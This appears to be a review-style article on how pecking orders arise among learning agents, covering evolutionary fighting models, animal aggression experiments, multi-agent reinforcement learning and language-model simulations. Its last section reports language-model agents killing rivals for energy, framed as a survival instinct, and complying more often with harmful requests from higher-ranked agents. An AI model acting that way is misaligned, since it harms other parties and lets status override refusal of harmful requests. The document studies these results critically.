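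Experimenters could also measure the carry-over directly, with the method biologists use on animals. They would train one copy of an agent against a programmed opponent that always yields, and another against one that always plays hawk. Both copies would then face an opponent whose number they had not seen in training, with learning switched off. The first copy would show a winner effect if it played hawk more often than the untrained agent, and the second would show a loser effect if it played hawk less often. If neither copy's behaviour towards the new opponent had changed, that would be strong evidence against the shared-network hypothesis.

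## What does an evolved taste for fighting add to learning?

An evolved taste for fighting can make an animal attack when there is nothing to win, and persist where a learner rewarded only for food would give up. A pecking order doesn't require such a taste, since the agents in Chicken Coop formed one without it. But real animals' behavior is both learned and inherited, and Olof Leimar of Stockholm University has built models in which simulated animals learn whom to fight and natural selection shapes how they learn.

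### One contest, step by step

Leimar published the first of these models in 2021, and *Reproductive skew, fighting costs and winner–loser effects in social dominance evolution* (Leimar and Bshary, 2022) extended it. Two animals meet for a contest of several rounds, and in each round each animal chooses whether to attack or submit.

Before choosing, each animal gets a rough impression of how its strength compares with its rival's. About half of the variation in these impressions comes from real differences in strength, and the rest is error. The animal's tendency to attack rival j is then

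f × s + (1 − f) × u(j) + g × x.

Here x is the impression, which is higher when the animal seems stronger than its rival. The term s is what the animal has learned from all its contests, and u(j) is what it has learned from contests with j alone. The number f sets how far it generalises from one rival to another, and g sets how much the impression counts. The probability of attacking is 1 / (1 + exp(−tendency)). The agents in Chicken Coop use one network for all opponents, so they may divide their learning in a similar way. In this model, though, the programmer wrote the division in and natural selection sets f.

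An animal that attacks gets a reward v, whatever its rival does. If both attack, they fight, and each also receives a penalty of about exp(−d), where d is its own strength minus its rival's. An animal that submits gets neither the reward nor the penalty.

Suppose v is 0.9 and A is half a unit stronger than B. When they fight, A's penalty is 0.61 and B's is 1.65, so A receives 0.29 and B receives −0.75. Each animal compares the reward it received with the reward it expected. If both expected about zero, A becomes more likely to attack and B less likely. These changes affect both s and u, so B also becomes a little more likely to submit to rivals it has never met. The contest ends when B submits to A's attacks for several rounds in a row.

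The reward v is an evolved drive, because the animal inherits it and receives it for the attack itself. It is also the only positive reward in the model's learning rule. Food and mates don't affect what an animal learns, and offspring arrive at the end of the season, when the contests are over. Selection favours high rank because it brings more offspring, but the only taste the animals have is for attacking, not for high rank.

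Between equally strong rivals, a fight brings each animal v − 1, an unopposed attack brings v, and submitting brings 0. This is a form of Chicken whenever v is between 0 and 1.

### Two thousand groups of eight

Leimar and Bshary simulated 2,000 groups of eight competitors that differed at random in strength. Each pair had up to ten contests in a season. Fighting caused damage, which weakened an animal and raised its risk of dying. The survivors then reproduced, and their offspring inherited the traits that control learning, with occasional mutations. This continued for thousands of generations.

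The simulations covered twelve situations. Rank determined 20, 50 or 100 per cent of a group's reproduction, and all surviving members shared the rest equally. The part that depended on rank either decreased steadily from the top animal to the bottom one or was concentrated more heavily at the top, in the extreme case going to the top animal alone.

Hierarchies formed in all twelve situations. Most fighting took place early in the season, and the vast majority of pairs settled their relationship in their first contest. Stronger animals usually ranked higher, with a correlation of 0.85 to 0.89 between strength and rank. The correlation fell to 0.75 to 0.80 when only the top animal gained from its rank, since the order of the others then hardly mattered.

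Middle-ranking animals generally fought the most, but those at the bottom often suffered the most damage, because each round hurts the weaker animal more and weakens it further. When only the top animal gained from rank and everyone shared 80 per cent of reproduction, the lowest animals fought less than the top ones. They had little chance of reaching the top, and staying out of fights protected their share of that 80 per cent.

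To test for winner and loser effects, Leimar and Bshary let the survivors recover and matched each with an inexperienced opponent of equal strength. Those that had ranked high tended to win, and those that had ranked low tended to lose. Since strength was equal, this difference must have come from what the survivors had learned. The loser effect was stronger than the winner effect, especially when much of reproduction did not depend on rank.

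Unlike the earlier winner-loser models, this one explains why a defeat should affect the next fight. A weak animal that generalises from a defeat avoids injuries from other rivals that would probably beat it too. The model also suggests that winner and loser effects should vary with how much an animal can gain without high rank.

When Leimar and Bshary made fighting free of damage and risk, the animals kept fighting and no hierarchy formed. Two learners playing Chicken also separate into a dominant and a subordinate only if fighting carries a penalty. So even animals with an evolved drive to fight need a reason to yield before a hierarchy can form.

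### How strong a taste evolves

*Effects of local versus global competition on reproductive skew and sex differences* (Leimar and Bshary, 2022) reports the values of v that evolved in a companion model under six situations. Competition is local when a group produces a fixed number of young, so one member's gain is another's loss. It is global when each animal's success depends on the resources it obtains relative to the whole population. In half of the situations, damage from fighting also made an animal a worse parent.

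| Competition | v if damage does not harm parenting | v if damage harms parenting |
|---|---|---|
| Global | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| Half local, half global | 0.93 | 0.74 |
| Local | 0.95 | 0.94 |

All six values of v are below 1, so a fight between equals is slightly unrewarding. A fight works out to be rewarding when the animal is stronger than its rival by more than −ln(v), which is 0.05 units when v is 0.95 and 0.56 units when v is 0.57. Strength has a standard deviation of 0.5 in the population, so animals with the strong taste will fight rivals close to their own strength, while those with the weak taste gain only from fighting much weaker ones.

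Animals fought about ten times as much under local competition without harm to parenting as under global competition with such harm. Other inherited traits also changed, so the difference was not due to v alone. The animals also inherited a strong initial tendency to attack. In all six situations, an animal with no experience, and so no past reward for fighting, would attack more than 98 per cent of the time if it had an even impression of its rival.

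The evolved values of f were between 0.08 and 0.25, so the animals learned mostly about individual rivals. Leimar's 2021 model helps explain why, because very strong generalisation in that model slowed the formation of a hierarchy and in extreme cases prevented it.

The positive values of v in the simulations show how strong the taste for fighting should be in different conditions, but not whether a reward for food could have taken its place. If v were zero, an unopposed attack would bring no more reward than submission and a fight would bring only a penalty, so learning would give an animal no lasting reason to attack. Setting v to zero and rewarding the winner of each contest with food would test whether food could supply that reason, and Leimar and Bshary have made their code public.

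### Why overvaluing a prize can pay

*Learning, exploitation and bias in games* (McNamara, Houston and Leimar, 2021) describes a related model that does reward its learners for gaining the resource. Members of simulated groups repeatedly played a hawk-dove game for a resource worth 2. If two animals fought, the loser's injury reduced its payoff by 4. The animals could not recognise one another.

In groups of ten, about half of the animals learned to play hawk most of the time and the rest learned to play dove. This supports the prediction that Chicken Coop agents that can't recognise their opponents will divide into two classes. The payoffs give a hawk in a group of five hawks and five doves an average of 0.67 per round, and a dove 0.44. When learning is unbiased, chance decides which animals become hawks.

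McNamara and colleagues then let the animals inherit a bias that multiplied the prize's value in learning but left the injury unchanged. A single animal that overvalued the prize did better than its unbiased rivals. It kept playing hawk even when it would have gained more immediately by playing dove, and the others learned to yield. If this persistence always made it one of the five hawks, it would gain 20 per cent more than the group average.

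The advantage disappeared as the bias spread. The evolved animals fought more, their average payoff fell, and hawks no longer did better than doves. But an animal that gave up the bias would not have gained, because its rivals would have learned to be more aggressive toward it. In groups of 50, almost no bias evolved, because one animal's persistence has little effect on what so many others learn.

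The bias makes up for a limitation of learners that consider only immediate reward. The subordinates in Chicken Coop, for example, won't accept losses now to reverse a relationship later. An animal that overvalues the prize may keep fighting long enough for its rival's behavior to change. A learner that gives enough weight to future rewards could in principle do the same without an evolved taste for fighting.

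McNamara and colleagues (2024) found that biases also evolve readily with a second learning method, where the inherited bias is an initial tendency towards one action. Selection to split the population into types with different biases was very weak in the hawk-dove game, but stronger in a game where some animals search for food and others take a share of what they find. When the animals reproduced asexually, three inherited types appeared in one version of that game. One overvalued food it had found itself, another overvalued food taken from others, and a third was nearly unbiased and learned whichever role its group left open.

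Learning also affected the evolution of fighting ability. In the hawk-dove game, a distinct group of very poor fighters evolved. They quickly learned not to play hawk, and they did better outside the contests because they had invested less in strength. Without learning, selection did not favour such a split. If subordinate animals are born weaker, their weakness could have evolved because learning had already created a role for animals that yield.

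### Do animals find fighting rewarding?

Experiments with mice and rats suggest that some animals find fighting rewarding even when no food is at stake. Researchers often test this by seeing whether an animal will work for the chance to fight. In *A critical role for cortical amygdala circuitry in shaping social encounters*, mice could press a lever that opened a door for 12 seconds, and an experimenter pushed in a subordinate mouse of the same sex. In *Attack Repertoires in Outbred Male CD1-Mice Are Associated with Nucleus Accumbens Neuroligin-2*, 35 aggressive males learned over seven days to press a lever for a young intruder. They pressed sooner and more often as the days passed, and they attacked more.

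Some mice even choose a chance to attack over food, so they can't be fighting for that food. *Operant social self-administration in male CD1 mice* describes earlier work by Golden and colleagues in which about 19 per cent of males made this choice and kept seeking fights despite punishment.

Researchers usually select aggressive mice beforehand, often excluding 20 to 30 per cent of candidates as too peaceful, so these results don't describe mice in general. The same study found that males of this strain will also press a lever for contact with another mouse through a mesh that prevents attacks. Some of the presses in the aggression experiments may therefore have been for company.

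Company may also explain part of a result in rats. In *An appetite for aggressive behavior?*, Börchers, Carl and colleagues (2023) housed male and female rats alone, with unlimited food. On four days, they put each rat for ten minutes in the half of a divided box it liked less, with an intruder about 30 per cent lighter. The rat also spent ten minutes alone in the other half. When the rats could later move freely between the empty halves, both sexes spent more time than before in the half where they had met the intruders.

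The rats spent more of their time with intruders on aggression than on friendly contact, which suggests that the fights mattered. But the other half had never held a companion, so a lonely rat might have come to prefer the intruders' side for the company, without enjoying victory. Putting a peaceful companion in the other half would help separate the two explanations.

Börchers and colleagues also found more dopamine activity in the nucleus accumbens, a brain area involved in reward, in rats that had just won than in rats that had been alone. A drug that blocks one type of dopamine receptor eliminated the preference for the side with intruders. The same drug reduces animals' preferences for places where they have received stimulants. This result therefore shows that the rats' preference depended on ordinary reward circuits, but not whether winning or company had created it. Börchers and colleagues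 also cite a study in which female mice of an aggressive strain did not find it rewarding to fight intruders of their own size.

*Neural circuits regulating social dominance implement a strategy predicted by evolutionary game theory* (2026) reports experiments on fights between male fruit flies. Silencing a circuit that includes dopamine neurons involved in learning from unpleasant events disrupted the point at which a losing male gives up, while activating the circuit caused rapid defeat. Activating dopamine neurons that signal reward promoted winning. The reward and penalty in Leimar's models therefore have plausible counterparts in the brain, although a circuit that can end a fight may not affect what the fly learns for the next one.

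Hormones can shift the balance between fighting and feeding. Leimar and Bshary describe a field experiment on cleaner fish, which feed by removing parasites from other fish. Females injected with testosterone became more aggressive towards subordinate females and spent less time with the fish they clean. The extra aggression was evidently not a way to get more food immediately. The hormone may have made attacking more rewarding, or it may have made attacks more likely without changing the reward.

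A lasting difference in rank is weaker evidence of an inherited taste. Reinwald, Ghanayem and colleagues (2026), in *Individual differences drive social hierarchies in mouse societies*, followed 79 male mice as they lived in groups of nine or ten and then moved to new groups. They ranked the mice by which one backed out when two met head-on in a tube. The mice largely kept their ranks when their companions changed. But they came from a highly inbred strain, so most genetic differences between them should have been small. Earlier wins and losses could have given them lasting habits, as the survivors in Leimar and Bshary's simulation carried the effects of one season into contests with strangers.

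Humans may learn dominance by building on more general drives. Davis and Montag (2026), in *Shedding light on social dominance within the affective neuroscience personality scales*, found that people who scored higher for social dominance also scored higher for anger and seeking, and lower for care. They take this as evidence that people learn to use dominance to obtain resources. These correlations between questionnaire answers would also fit a separate inherited drive for dominance that tends to accompany anger.

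### A chase reward for simulated fish

A designer can also write a taste for attacking directly into a learning agent. *DeepFoids* (Ishiwaka, Zeng and colleagues, 2022) used reinforcement learning to simulate fish in farm cages and produce realistic images for training a program to count fish. Its dominant fish chase subordinates, but neither the chasing nor the ranks emerged from competition.

The reward function includes a chase reward. A dominant fish in chase mode gains reward for swimming towards its target and 100 points for hitting it, compared with 2 points per step for swimming properly. The target gains reward for swimming away. The program starts chases at random, and Ishiwaka and colleagues made 20 per cent of the fish dominant in advance. The reward has no term for food, so a chase can't be a way to get any. The fish learn how to steer during a chase, but not whether to start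 one or who should yield.

### Learners with and without the drive

The next table compares Chicken Coop, where agents receive reward only for the outcome of each contest, with Leimar and Bshary's models.

| | Chicken Coop | Evolved taste for attacking |
|---|---|---|
| Stable hierarchies form | Yes | Yes |
| Fights must be costly | Yes, by calculation | Yes, in simulation |
| Who reaches the top | Arbitrary | Usually a strong animal |
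| Time for a pair to settle | More than 100 rounds | Usually one contest |
| Wins and losses affect contests with strangers | Not tested | Yes |
| Reason to attack when there is no prize | None | The attack itself |

Most of the differences between the simulated animals and the agents in Chicken Coop have causes other than the taste for attacking. Strong animals reach the top because the animals differ in strength, while the Chicken Coop agents are identical. The animals settle quickly because evolution has tuned how fast they learn and because they get an impression of a rival's strength, and the Chicken Coop agents have neither advantage.

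Adding a taste for attacking to Chicken Coop would separate its effects from these other differences. Suppose that an agent receives a bonus of b points whenever it plays hawk. If its rival plays hawk with probability q, its gain from playing hawk instead of dove becomes

5 + b − 13q.

If only one of the six agents had a bonus of 2, it would gain from pressing as long as its rival pressed no more than 54 per cent of the time, compared with 38 per cent without the bonus. That agent would probably rise to the top. If all six had the same bonus, chance would again decide the order. With a bonus above 8, an agent would gain from pressing even against a rival that always fought back, so no agent would have a reason to yield and the hierarchy would collapse.

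The bonus makes the clearest difference when there is no prize. If playing hawk against a dove earned nothing and the other payoffs stayed the same, the gain from pressing would be b − 8q. Without a bonus, this is never positive, so an agent could not gain by pressing. With a bonus of 1 point, an agent would do better to press against a rival that yields and to yield to a rival that presses, so the agents could form a pecking order even without a prize.

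## When do learners share, take turns or follow a leader instead?

Learners can share a resource or take turns using it instead of forming a pecking order, but both require something the agents in Chicken Coop lack, such as a stake in each other's reward or a way to tell whose turn it is. Agents also stop attacking when food is plentiful or a rival is hard to exclude, but only because an attack then gains them little.

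### A stake in each other's reward

Rewarding each agent partly for what the others receive can change the outcome. Guo and colleagues trained agents that hand over a fixed share of every reward to the rest of the group. Let w be the weight an agent gives another agent's reward relative to its own. With w = 0, each agent tries to maximize only its own reward, and with w = 1, they all try to maximize the group's total. The table gives the returns in four settings.

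| Game | w = 0 | w = 0.25 | w = 0.5 | w = 0.75 | w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvest, open map | 67 | 70 | 283 | 393 | 420 |
| Harvest, rooms with one entrance | 71 | 191 | 311 | 323 | 338 |
| Coins | 39 | 93 | 162 | 163 | 164 |
| Clean Up | 0 | 1,260 | 1,780 | 1,310 | 970 |

Coins shows most directly how sharing discourages harm. Two players collect coins of two colours, one colour for each player. A player earns 1 point for any coin, but if it is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. Taking such a coin is therefore worth 1 − 2w, while leaving it for the other player to collect is worth w. Leaving it is better once w exceeds 1/3, which fits the near-perfect return at w = 0.5.

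In Harvest, walls made no difference to purely selfish agents, but they helped agents that gave a little weight to each other's rewards. At w = 0.25, the return was 191 in rooms with one entrance and 70 on the open map. Guo and colleagues found that a single selfish agent could ruin the open map for everyone by eating the last apples in each patch. On the map with rooms, it had to find its way into the second room before it could do the same there.

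Sharing more of the reward doesn't always raise returns. In Clean Up, the river-cleaning game, full sharing brought little more than half the return of partial sharing (w = 0.5). Guo and colleagues suggest that agents with a common reward struggle to learn which of their own actions helped, and can benefit from others' work without contributing.

These returns measure how well the group did, but not who yielded to whom. A calculation for Chicken suggests that sharing would not always remove dominance. Pressing against a dove earns an agent 5 points and takes 2 from its rival, so it is worth 5 − 2w. Two doves get nothing, so pressing against a dove is still better than joining it even at w = 1, and one agent would still learn to press and the other to yield. But the subordinate would no longer suffer for it, because yielding to a hawk is worth −2 + 5w, which reaches zero at w = 0.4. At w =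 1, both agents value the outcome at 3.

Sharing removes the dominance relationship itself only if the pair does better when neither agent presses. If two doves received 2 points each instead of nothing, yielding to a dove would be worth 2 + 2w. With w above 0.75, this is more than the 5 − 2w from pressing, so both agents would learn to yield.

### Built-in fairness

A designer can also give agents a preference about how rewards are divided. *Social value orientation*, a term from psychology, describes how much a person cares about others' outcomes relative to their own. Guo and colleagues express it as an angle, the arctangent of the ratio of the others' average reward to the agent's own. Each agent has a target angle and loses reward in proportion to how far the actual angle is from it. A target of 45 degrees means equal rewards, and 90 degrees means the others get everything.

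In Coins, raising the target angle from 0 to 45 degrees increased the return from 12 to 160. In Harvest on the open map, the same change lowered the return from 80 to 68, and only a target of 67.5 degrees improved it greatly, to 238. This is probably because the angle depends on the ratio of rewards, not their size. Agents that strip an orchard at the same speed earn equal rewards, so a preference for equality gives them no reason to stop.

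Guo and colleagues call a target of 0 degrees individualistic, but their formula makes it slightly competitive. An agent with this target loses reward when the others' earnings rise relative to its own, so it has a reason to keep their earnings down. In Coins, such agents had a return of 12, compared with 39 for agents rewarded only for their own coins. In Mushrooms, where some of the food benefits other players, the returns were 6 and 232. Returns did not drop this way in Harvest, and Guo and colleagues had chosen the strength of the penalty to suit altruistic agents. Still, the Coins and Mushrooms results are what we would expect from an intrinsic reward for being ahead.

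*Inequity aversion* is a dislike of unequal outcomes. *Self-concept in fairness and rule establishment during a competitive game* (Lee, Kim and Cho, 2015) describes a well-known version by the economists Fehr and Schmidt. A player's reward falls by α times the gap when it is behind and by β times the gap when it is ahead, where α is at least as large as β.

When one player presses and the other yields in Chicken, their payoffs differ by 7 points. If β measures an agent's dislike of being ahead and α its dislike of being behind, pressing against a dove is worth 5 − 7β and yielding to a hawk is worth −2 − 7α. When β is above 0.71, pressing against a dove is worse than yielding to it, so a strong dislike of being ahead could end the hierarchy peacefully. When α is above 1.14, yielding to a hawk is worse than the −10 from fighting it, so agents that strongly disliked only being behind would end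 the hierarchy by fighting all the time. Edward Hughes and colleagues reported in 2018 that inequity aversion improves cooperation, but they studied dilemmas in which restraint is rewarded later, not Chicken.

Lee and colleagues adapt the formula to repeated games by comparing the players' running totals. A player that has fallen behind then has a reason to press next time, and a player that is ahead has a reason to yield, which could lead them to take turns.

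### Why Chicken Coop agents can't alternate

Two agents that took turns pressing in Chicken would average 1.5 each. But an agent in Chicken Coop sees only its opponent's number, so it presses against that opponent with the same probability whatever happened last time. If both agents press with probability p, each averages

3p − 13p².

This peaks at about 0.17, when p is 3/26. Even that outcome is unstable, because either agent could gain 3.5 points a round by pressing instead of yielding.

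Turn-taking, like dominance, is a convention that the agents need no extra incentive to keep once they have started. In every round one agent presses and the other yields, so each does best by keeping to its turn even if it cares only about the current round. To alternate, the agents need a signal that both can observe, such as the result of the last round or a clock.

Learners might still fail to find this convention. Suppose Chicken Coop showed each pair a light that was red or green at random. Each colour would in effect be a separate game of Chicken. If the two games settled independently, half the pairs would swap roles when the colour changed, and in the other half the same agent would press under both colours. In practice, fewer pairs would probably swap, because what an agent learned under one colour would affect what it did under the other.

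### Learners and people that take turns

Memory alone doesn't reliably produce turn-taking. In *Noncooperative Human-AI Agent Dynamics* (2026), learners remembered the last two rounds of Chicken, but their policies still settled into a fixed action or a random mixture of actions.

*Universal Learning of Repeated Matrix Games* reports different outcomes in two similar games. In Battle of the Sexes, a couple want to spend the evening together but prefer different places. Two copies of a general-purpose learner came to alternate between the places. In Chicken, the same two copies had trouble breaking the symmetry between them. When one of them played Chicken against a different kind of learner, it dominated because it quickly learned not to yield, after which its opponent could only learn to yield.

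Simple learners can learn to take turns, but slowly. In Battle of the Exes, two players who make the same choice get nothing, and if they choose differently, one gets 3 and the other 2. According to *Loss aversion fosters coordination among independent reinforcement learners* (2019), independent learners that chose simultaneously came to take turns if their discount factor was above 0.995 and they played more than 100,000 episodes, while people needed about 25. Agents learned to take turns much sooner when loss aversion was added to their rewards. In a version where agents moved towards their choice step by step, those without loss aversion learned to put off the decision by switching back and forth forever.

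People coordinate better when they can see each other move. Hawkins and Goldstone (2016), in *The Formation of Social Conventions in Real-Time Environments*, found that players who steered towards their choice in real time coordinated more often than players who chose simultaneously. Some pairs alternated almost perfectly.

Alternation also requires learners to choose with little randomness. *How individuals learn to take turns* describes a learning rule by which drivers choose a route based on their own last choice and how many others took each route. The drivers could coordinate their turns only if their behaviour became almost deterministic. Random exploration can therefore disrupt alternation, even though it helps learners discover new patterns.

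Learners in larger groups can earn nearly equal rewards with little turn-taking. *The Coordination Gap* (Papadopoulos, Freire and colleagues, 2026) studied groups of two to ten learners competing for a jar of honey. An agent that reaches the jar alone gets the full reward. If several arrive together, each gets a small share, but if the whole group arrives together, nobody gets anything. Rewards were often more than 90 per cent equal, but on one measure the learners alternated 34 to 74 per cent less than agents acting at random.

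This result is unsurprising given the payoffs. An agent that holds back gets nothing, so it can't do worse by rushing in. In a group of three or more, it even gets a small share if it joins a single rival at the jar. Yielding never benefits an agent in the current round, so the game doesn't support a pecking order either.

People who can remember the past and care about fairness don't always take turns. Lee and colleagues had 72 students play 100 rounds of Chicken in pairs. Some pairs alternated, some both swerved, some kept crashing, and some settled into an unfair pattern. A driver who swerved alone lost money to the other, so alternating earned no more on average than both swerving every round. The payoffs in Chicken Coop would give a pair more reason to alternate.

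In *Human and macaque pairs employ different coordination strategies*, 19 pairs of people played a version of Battle of the Sexes. Ten pairs took turns, but five settled on a choice that always favoured the same player. *The role of dominance in sibling relationships* reports that the siblings who played Chicken most aggressively crashed more, took turns less and scored fewer points than the least aggressive group, which suggests that constant aggression is a poor strategy against a rival that won't reliably yield.

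### Does an outside authority bring equality?

The philosopher Thomas Hobbes argued that people escape a war of all against all by submitting to a sovereign. Long (2019), in *Escaping the State of Nature*, tested this idea with four learning agents on a grid of 16 squares. An agent claims squares by moving across them and earns one point per turn for each square it holds. If it invades a rival's square, it gains 10 points and the rival loses 25. Ordinary Q-learners kept invading each other and did hardly better than agents that moved at random.

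Long then let every agent learn from the others' experiences as if they were its own. The agents also voted regularly on whether to defer to a "Sovereign". If a majority voted to defer, everyone received a bonus. If not, those who had voted to defer lost 10 points. In this setup, invasions fell to zero.

The Sovereign is a rule of the game, not a fifth agent. After a successful vote, every agent has to stay where it is and farm until the next vote. This makes invasion impossible, so the agents learned to vote for peace without having to learn to keep it. The 15-point bonus also gave them a strong incentive to vote that way, since an average holding of four squares brings only 4 points per turn. The ordinary Q-learners received the same bonus in their scores, but Long's program didn't let them learn from it, so the comparison doesn't show that they would have kept fighting if they had been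 able to learn from the bonus.

All four agents received the same bonus, but their farming income still depended on how much territory they held, so a successful vote protected whatever an agent had already seized. The agents were not equal, though none of them became the new ruler. Long reports the group's total score, which doesn't show how unequal the holdings were.

Long suggests making the Sovereign a separate agent. The result would depend on that agent's reward. When Perolat and colleagues gave only one of twelve agents a beam, it used the beam to keep a rich territory for itself.

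The invading agents probably had no pecking order to replace. Long matched peaceful and aggressive policies against each other, and in about two-thirds of 15 trials the payoffs formed a Stag Hunt, though the differences were small. In a Stag Hunt, an agent's best response is to do what the other does, whether that is keeping the peace or attacking. A victim therefore has no reason to yield, so a dominance relationship can't last.

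Agents might also punish each other without an outside authority. To protect a dove in Chicken, other agents would have to take more than 5 points from the hawk each time it pressed. But if punishing lowers an agent's own reward, it has no incentive to protect the victim unless it shares in the victim's reward or stands to benefit later.

### Leaders and followers

A group can also have a hierarchy without any fighting. In *Emergence of Hierarchies in Multi-Agent Self-Organizing Systems Pursuing a Joint Objective*, three agents learned to push a box past obstacles to a target. The experimenters measured how much each agent's action would change if another agent's position or speed changed slightly. Agent i's score was

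D(i) = Σ [influence of i on j − influence of j on i],

summed over the other two agents, and the agent with the highest score counted as the leader.

The agent that started directly behind the box led while the team pushed straight ahead. Another took over when the box had to turn between two obstacles, and the first led again on the way to the target. When the target was on the other side, the third agent led the turn. Changing the networks' random starting weights also changed the pattern, and in some runs one agent led throughout.

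The agents learned these roles, since nobody had assigned a leader. But the scores always add up to zero, so one agent must come first unless all three scores are zero. Untrained networks would almost certainly also have a "leader" by this measure. A high score also needn't mean that an agent guides the others. Collisions carry a 50-point penalty, so the others may react strongly to an agent just because it is in their way.

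In Mao and Tino's model, rank comes from inherited ability and fixed rules, not from learning. When three agents look for food together, an agent's chance of leading rises exponentially with its ability, but its share of the food rises very little. Ability scores start near 100, and an agent scoring 101 gets only about 1 per cent more food than one scoring 100.

Mao and Tino measured the hierarchy by who had followed whom. Typical mutations of 1 or 2 points consistently produced a stable hierarchy, while mutations of 0.1 points or less did not. Cooperation gives able agents more followers but doesn't make any agent more able, so an agent can't improve its chance of leading through its own experience.

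Imitation can produce leaders too. Auber (2026), in *Emergence, Asymmetry, and Value in AI Networks*, gave each of 9 to 25 copies of a language model a small square of a shared picture, without telling them what to draw. In the final version of the experiment, the program ranked the agents by how well they predicted the picture's development and showed them all the ranking, so they could follow the best predictors. Some agents led for a while, partly because being copied made the picture easier for them to predict. When a new pattern appeared elsewhere, the lead often passed to another agent.

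Auber built in the ranking and the option to follow, but didn't set which agent would lead. The agents received no training during the experiment, so their changing ranks didn't come from reinforcement learning.

Auber also considers whether the ranking system created the hierarchy, and points out that agents had already copied some neighbours more than others in an earlier version without rankings. Its agents had instructions to copy a neighbour whenever they couldn't describe the picture briefly. Some inequality would arise by chance. If nine agents each copied another at random, the probability that every agent would be copied exactly once is about 0.1 per cent. Auber reports that the differences lasted from one cycle to the next, which is harder to attribute to chance. But the agents' positions in the picture could explain why they lasted, and Auber did not control for position. Moving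 the agents around while hiding their scores would show whether the same ones still attracted followers.

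## What do hierarchies among language-model agents show?

Agents built on language models attack rivals, defer to superiors and follow leaders in simulations, but they may have copied this behaviour from people instead of discovering that it benefits them. A language model is a program that learns to predict text from a vast collection of human writing. Although the model has no evolved drives, it learns from the writing of people who had them and who wrote a great deal about war, bosses and revenge.

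The agents in Chicken Coop began with untrained networks, so their pecking orders could come only from learning the game. A language model has already been trained on text when the game begins, and in most simulations its network doesn't change during play. The experimenters describe a situation in a prompt, and the model outputs an action. It may attack because the prompt resembles stories in which people attack, or because it infers from the stated rules that an attack would bring food. The action is the same in both cases, and the model's explanation can't show which cause was responsible, because the explanation may also be copied from stories.

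### Killing for energy

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) put language-model agents on a 30-by-30 grid modelled on Sugarscape, a classic simulation. An agent uses 2 units of energy to move and 1 to stay put, and it dies if it runs out. A food source supplies 50 units. Agents can send messages, give energy away, use 150 units to reproduce, or kill another agent and take its energy.

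In the harshest test, two agents stood side by side with 20 units each and no food. An agent that stayed still would last about 20 steps, and immediately killing the other would roughly double that. The table gives the percentage of trials with attacks and with sharing, first with the standard prompt and then with one added sentence: "You are a player in a simulation game."

| Model | Attack | Share | Attack ("game") | Share ("game") |
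|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83 | 0 | 17 | 17 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 17 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 17 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0 | 83 | 0 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Masumori and Ikegami conclude that these models have survival instincts and that larger models are more aggressive. Their results don't support the second claim, since GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked. Five of the eight models never attacked, although all eight faced the same shortage.

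The prompt didn't instruct the agents to survive, but much of the drama came from its wording. It said that they would die without energy and could "attack and kill" others to get it, and it asked for their "thoughts and feelings" before each action. One agent messaged its victim, "Apologies, but I need energy to survive. Initiating attack." The apology, which sounds like a line from a film, brought the attacker no energy.

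Masumori and Ikegami take GPT-4o's restraint in the "game" condition as a sign that its aggression elsewhere may be a genuine instinct. But the added sentence changed neither the food supply nor the consequences of an attack, so an agent that responded only to those would have behaved the same with or without it. The drop in aggression looks more like a response to wording. Even that is uncertain, because the percentages and their spread are consistent with only six trials per condition. If the sentence had no effect, a difference as large as GPT-4o's would arise by chance about 8 per cent of the time.

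In another test, agents received instructions to fetch a treasure and a warning that the poison in their path would kill them. Four models obeyed in only a third of trials. The models that always obeyed advanced about 7 squares on average, compared with 13 or 14 along a safe path, so the poison probably stopped them before they reached the treasure. The others may have lost nothing by turning back, which makes their caution weak evidence of a drive to survive.

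The study didn't measure ranks. Killing a rival is also a poor way to establish a dominance relationship, because the rival has to survive to yield in later encounters.

The same model can also look selfish in one simulation and generous in another. In *The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society*, Li, Jia and Zhao (2025) had 225 agents choose among nine city blocks, where moving to a more comfortable block could leave the whole population worse off. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had attacked in half of the Sugarscape trials, consistently put the collective good first, even when that left it worse off. The prompt told the agents to consider both their own satisfaction and everyone's. The two results are easier to explain if the model follows cues in its prompt than if it has a fixed drive to compete.

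### Bosses and subordinates

In some experiments, researchers assign ranks before the agents talk. Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?*, cast six language models in 14 pairs of unequal roles, such as principal and teacher or bishop and priest. The agents then talked for up to 15 turns. In some conversations one agent tried to change the other's mind, and in others it made a request that a language model should refuse.

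As expected, agents running on every model persuaded subordinates slightly more often than superiors, and complied slightly more often with harmful requests from superiors than with those from subordinates. GPT-5 agents persuaded a subordinate in 18.2 per cent of conversations and a superior in 15.7 per cent. They complied with 7.4 per cent of harmful requests from a superior and 5.2 per cent of those from a subordinate. Across the six models, the gap ranged from 1.6 to 6.4 percentage points for persuasion and from 2.0 to 3.7 for harmful compliance.

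The prompts assigned the ranks, and the agents had nothing to gain by obeying, so the subordinates didn't learn to comply by winning or losing contests over a resource. Vijjini told Science News, in *AI may respond differently to bosses and subordinates*, that the models "are simply copying what's happening in the dynamics of the real conversation". The effect of rank was strongest early in a conversation and usually faded slightly, whereas the agents in Chicken Coop developed ranks only after meeting many times.

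Vijjini and colleagues looked for the source of the effect by comparing versions of two models before and after preference tuning, a stage of training that steers a model towards answers people prefer. The gaps hardly changed, so they attribute the effect mainly to the original training on text. That is plausible, but both versions had also been trained on example conversations after the text training, and this could have taught them deference too. Comparing them with models that had only the original text training would separate the two explanations.

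Rank affected persuasion less in larger models, with the gap falling from 6.1 points in a small Llama model to 1.6 in a larger one. The trend for harmful compliance is less clear, because the smaller model's gap was 2.0 points and the paper gives the larger model's as 2.1 in one place and 1.1 in another. Instructing GPT-5 agents not to show these effects almost eliminated both gaps, along with nearly all persuasion and harmful compliance.

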